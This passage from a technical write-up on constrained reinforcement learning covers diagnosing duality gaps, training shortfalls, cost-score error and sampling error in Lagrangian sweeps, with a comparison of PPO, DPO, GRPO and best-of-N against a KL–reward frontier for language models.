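The standard error of each distance is about 1.8. In the flat-edge case, all three runs lie within one standard error of the chord. In the dent case, the middle run is five standard errors below the chord.

A run on the chord shows that the class contains such a policy, so any duality gap at that budget is too small to measure. A run below the chord is less conclusive, because it may mean a dent or it may mean that the direct method trained badly. To find out which, the operator can run each of the two end policies in half the episodes, train a new network to imitate the mixture, and measure the result. If the network reaches a reward of about 50 at a cost of about 25, any dent is too small to matter. If it falls short, it is at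 least a good starting point for another direct run.

A test that takes less compute is to change λ slowly, first up and then down, starting each run from the previous run's policy. In the two-gate problem, an agent that can tell the gates apart switches at λ = 1 in both directions. When the gates look identical and the reward is p², an agent that starts at p = 1 stays there until λ reaches 2, and one that starts at p = 0 stays there until λ falls to 0. If the policy jumps at different values of λ on the way up and on the way down, that suggests a dent, though any other local optimum would look similar.

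### Five parts of the lost reward

Even when there is a dent, the duality gap is only part of the distance from the chord. For a policy that meets its budget, the total loss splits into five differences. Let P_true be the best reward of any policy whose true cost is within budget, and let P* be the best reward when the learned cost score replaces the true cost. D_θ is the dual value for the policy class, and P_θ is the best reward in that class within the budget. R(π) is the trained policy's expected reward, and R̂ is its measured reward. The values are invented to fit the dent case at a budget of 25, where P_true is 56 and R̂ is 41.

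| Part | Difference | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the cost score | P_true − P* | 56 − 54 = 2 |
| Restricted class | P* − D_θ | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Duality gap within the class | D_θ − P_θ | 50 − 42 = 8 |
| Incomplete maximisation | P_θ − R(π) | 42 − 40.4 = 1.6 |
| Sampling error | R(π) − R̂ | 40.4 − 41 = −0.6 |

The operator sees a run 9 points below the chord. The gap accounts for 8 of these points, poor training for 1.6 and luck for −0.6. The sweep does not show the 6 points above the chord. If a policy is over budget, the same split works with the policy's own cost in place of d, because by Everett's theorem a true maximiser of the Lagrangian is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost.

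**Sampling error** is the easiest part to check and should come first. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the mean over 100 test episodes has a standard error of 5, a fifth of a budget of 25. Reducing it to 1 takes 2,500 episodes. Sampling error can also bias the choice of multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* considers every weight whose return is no more than two standard errors below the unpenalised return, and picks the one with the fewest violations. With fewer test episodes, this band widens and harsher weights qualify, so noise pushes the choice towards caution.

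**Incomplete maximisation** shows up when the operator scores every policy in the sweep at every multiplier, which takes no extra training. If a policy trained at λ = 0.9 has a higher Lagrangian at λ = 1.1 than the policy trained at 1.1, the second run did not fully maximise its Lagrangian. An even simpler test is that a looser budget can never lower the best achievable reward, and published results sometimes fail it. On the Ant task of Spoor and colleagues, raising the cost limit from 25 to 400 lowered the basic rule's average return from 3,387 to 2,727. Training at the looser limit must therefore have lost at least the difference, which is about two standard errors. They also found that soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, traced a worse frontier than PPO on one task, and interpreted this as a difference in constraint geometry. The networks were the same size, so it is more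 likely a difference in how well each algorithm trains them.

A shortfall can come from ordinary training problems that have nothing to do with duality. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return on a navigation task to about zero. In another run, the predicted future cost drifted to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed. *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning* (Ruchte and Grabocka, 2021) notes that gradient training of a network does not solve the weighted problem exactly, so a sweep gives only an approximate frontier. Its method trains one network that takes the objective weights as an input, and added 7% to the training time of a large image classifier. This would greatly reduce the computation needed for a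 sweep, but errors at one multiplier can then spread to the others.

**The duality gap** is the part that the direct runs measure, once longer training has stopped improving them.

**A restricted policy class** lowers the whole envelope, so no sweep within the class can detect it. The operator has to enlarge the class, for instance with memory or a bigger network, and repeat the sweep near the budget. If the envelope rises, the old class was limiting the reward. If only the direct runs rise, the old class had a duality gap, as with the merged cells in the gridworld of Paternain and colleagues.

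**Error in the cost score** has to be checked with evidence from outside the training loop, such as a count of real collisions or human ratings of the trained model's responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned score can fit every human comparison and still be badly wrong. If annotators compare refusals only with refusals and full answers only with full answers, the data determine the ranking within each group but not the offset between the groups. The paper's example concerns reward scores, but cost scores have the same weakness, so the ratings should include comparisons across groups. Agreement among several scoring networks is weaker evidence, because averaging them cancels independent errors but keeps shared ones.

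### An upper bound that needs no training

The line heights in a sweep are upper bounds on the reward within budget only if training is exact, because a half-trained policy's line may be too low. Suppose the runs at λ = 1.1 in the invented sweep had reached a reward of only 32 at a cost of 10. The line height would be 48.5, although a mixture of the properly trained end policies earns 50 within budget. An operator who took 48.5 for an upper bound would wrongly conclude that no policy within budget can earn more.

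For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the operator can avoid this problem by minimising the closed-form dual function on samples from the reference model, then comparing the result with the trained model's reward minus its KL penalty. The difference includes the shortfalls from the class restriction, the duality gap and incomplete training, so a small difference means that none of them is large. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison between predicted and actual safety scores.

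The estimate is itself biased low when there are too few samples per prompt, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true mean. In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, the true dual value is 0.292. With two samples per prompt, the estimate is 0.282 even with unlimited prompts, so the best policy would appear to beat the theoretical limit. Adding samples per prompt until the estimate stops rising reduces this bias.

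### How far trained models fall below the KL–reward frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this idea to measure how much achievable reward common training methods miss. Their problem has no separate safety cost and constrains only the KL divergence from the reference model, with β as the multiplier. The KL divergence is convex and the reference model's divergence from itself is zero, so there is no duality gap over all response distributions. Varying β in the closed form therefore traces the whole frontier.

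If π_β is the optimal model at β, its gain in expected reward over the reference model is exactly

β [ KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β) ]

This follows from writing r as β log(π_β/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, averaging it under each of the two models, and subtracting. The gain also equals the covariance, under the reference model, between r and e^(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β). Estimating the covariance requires samples from only the reference model, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 per prompt.

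They compared the frontier with PPO, DPO, best-of-N and GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The two tasks were making Zephyr-7B safer on prompts designed to elicit harm and improving Pythia-1B's summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives each method's highest reward gain across all the settings they tried, up to a KL divergence of 9.14 for safety and 7.96 for summaries.

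| Method | Safety gain | Share of limit | Summary gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The shares are only a rough guide because the best gains may occur at different divergences, but the three trained methods were well below the frontier at every divergence tested. The near-perfect score of best-of-N is partly a result of how the frontier was estimated. With n samples, the estimated frontier cannot extend past a divergence of ln n (9.2 for 10,000 samples), and near that point it amounts to picking the best sample, as best-of-10,000 does. The agreement between best-of-N and the estimated frontier at lower divergences is better evidence, because the estimate there barely changed between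 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

None of these shortfalls is itself a duality gap. Computing the gap would require the network's own dual value and the best reward it can achieve within the KL budget, and the study measures neither. Each shortfall combines all sources of loss, from the class restriction to sampling error. For DPO, it also includes a mismatch of objectives, because DPO trains on human comparisons and never uses the reward score.

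Much of the loss in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' sweep seems to come from tuning, although they suspect a structural limitation of the trained methods. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, safety gains ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across PPO settings and from 0.512 to 1.690 across DPO settings. Since GRPO brought that model to 2.117, at least 1.2 of the worst PPO run's 1.85-point shortfall cannot be due to the network. Training the same model to imitate best-of-N responses would help explain the remaining 0.65 points between GRPO and the limit, because a score near 2.7 would show that the network was not the cause. Such a model would also be useful in practice, since best-of-N needed nearly 10,000 responses per prompt to score that high.

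### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Results change on fresh episodes | Sampling error | Test on more episodes; train for a slightly tighter budget |
| Another run's policy scores higher at this λ, or a looser budget earns less | Incomplete maximisation | Fix learning rates and cost predictions; restart from the better policy |
| Cost and multiplier keep rising and falling in turn | Oscillating updates | Smaller multiplier steps or a proportional term |
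| Cost jumps with λ, and direct runs land on the chord | Flat edge | Mix the two end policies, or keep a direct run |
| Cost jumps with λ, and well-trained direct runs stay below the chord | Dent, with a duality gap | Mix policies if that is acceptable; otherwise use an augmented Lagrangian |
| The envelope rises when the agent gets memory or a larger network | Restricted class | Keep the larger class |
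| Measured cost is within budget, but independent raters find harm | Error in the cost score | Label the trained model's own responses and retrain the score |
| Even a policy trained only to minimise cost is over budget | Budget out of reach | Raise the budget or change the task |
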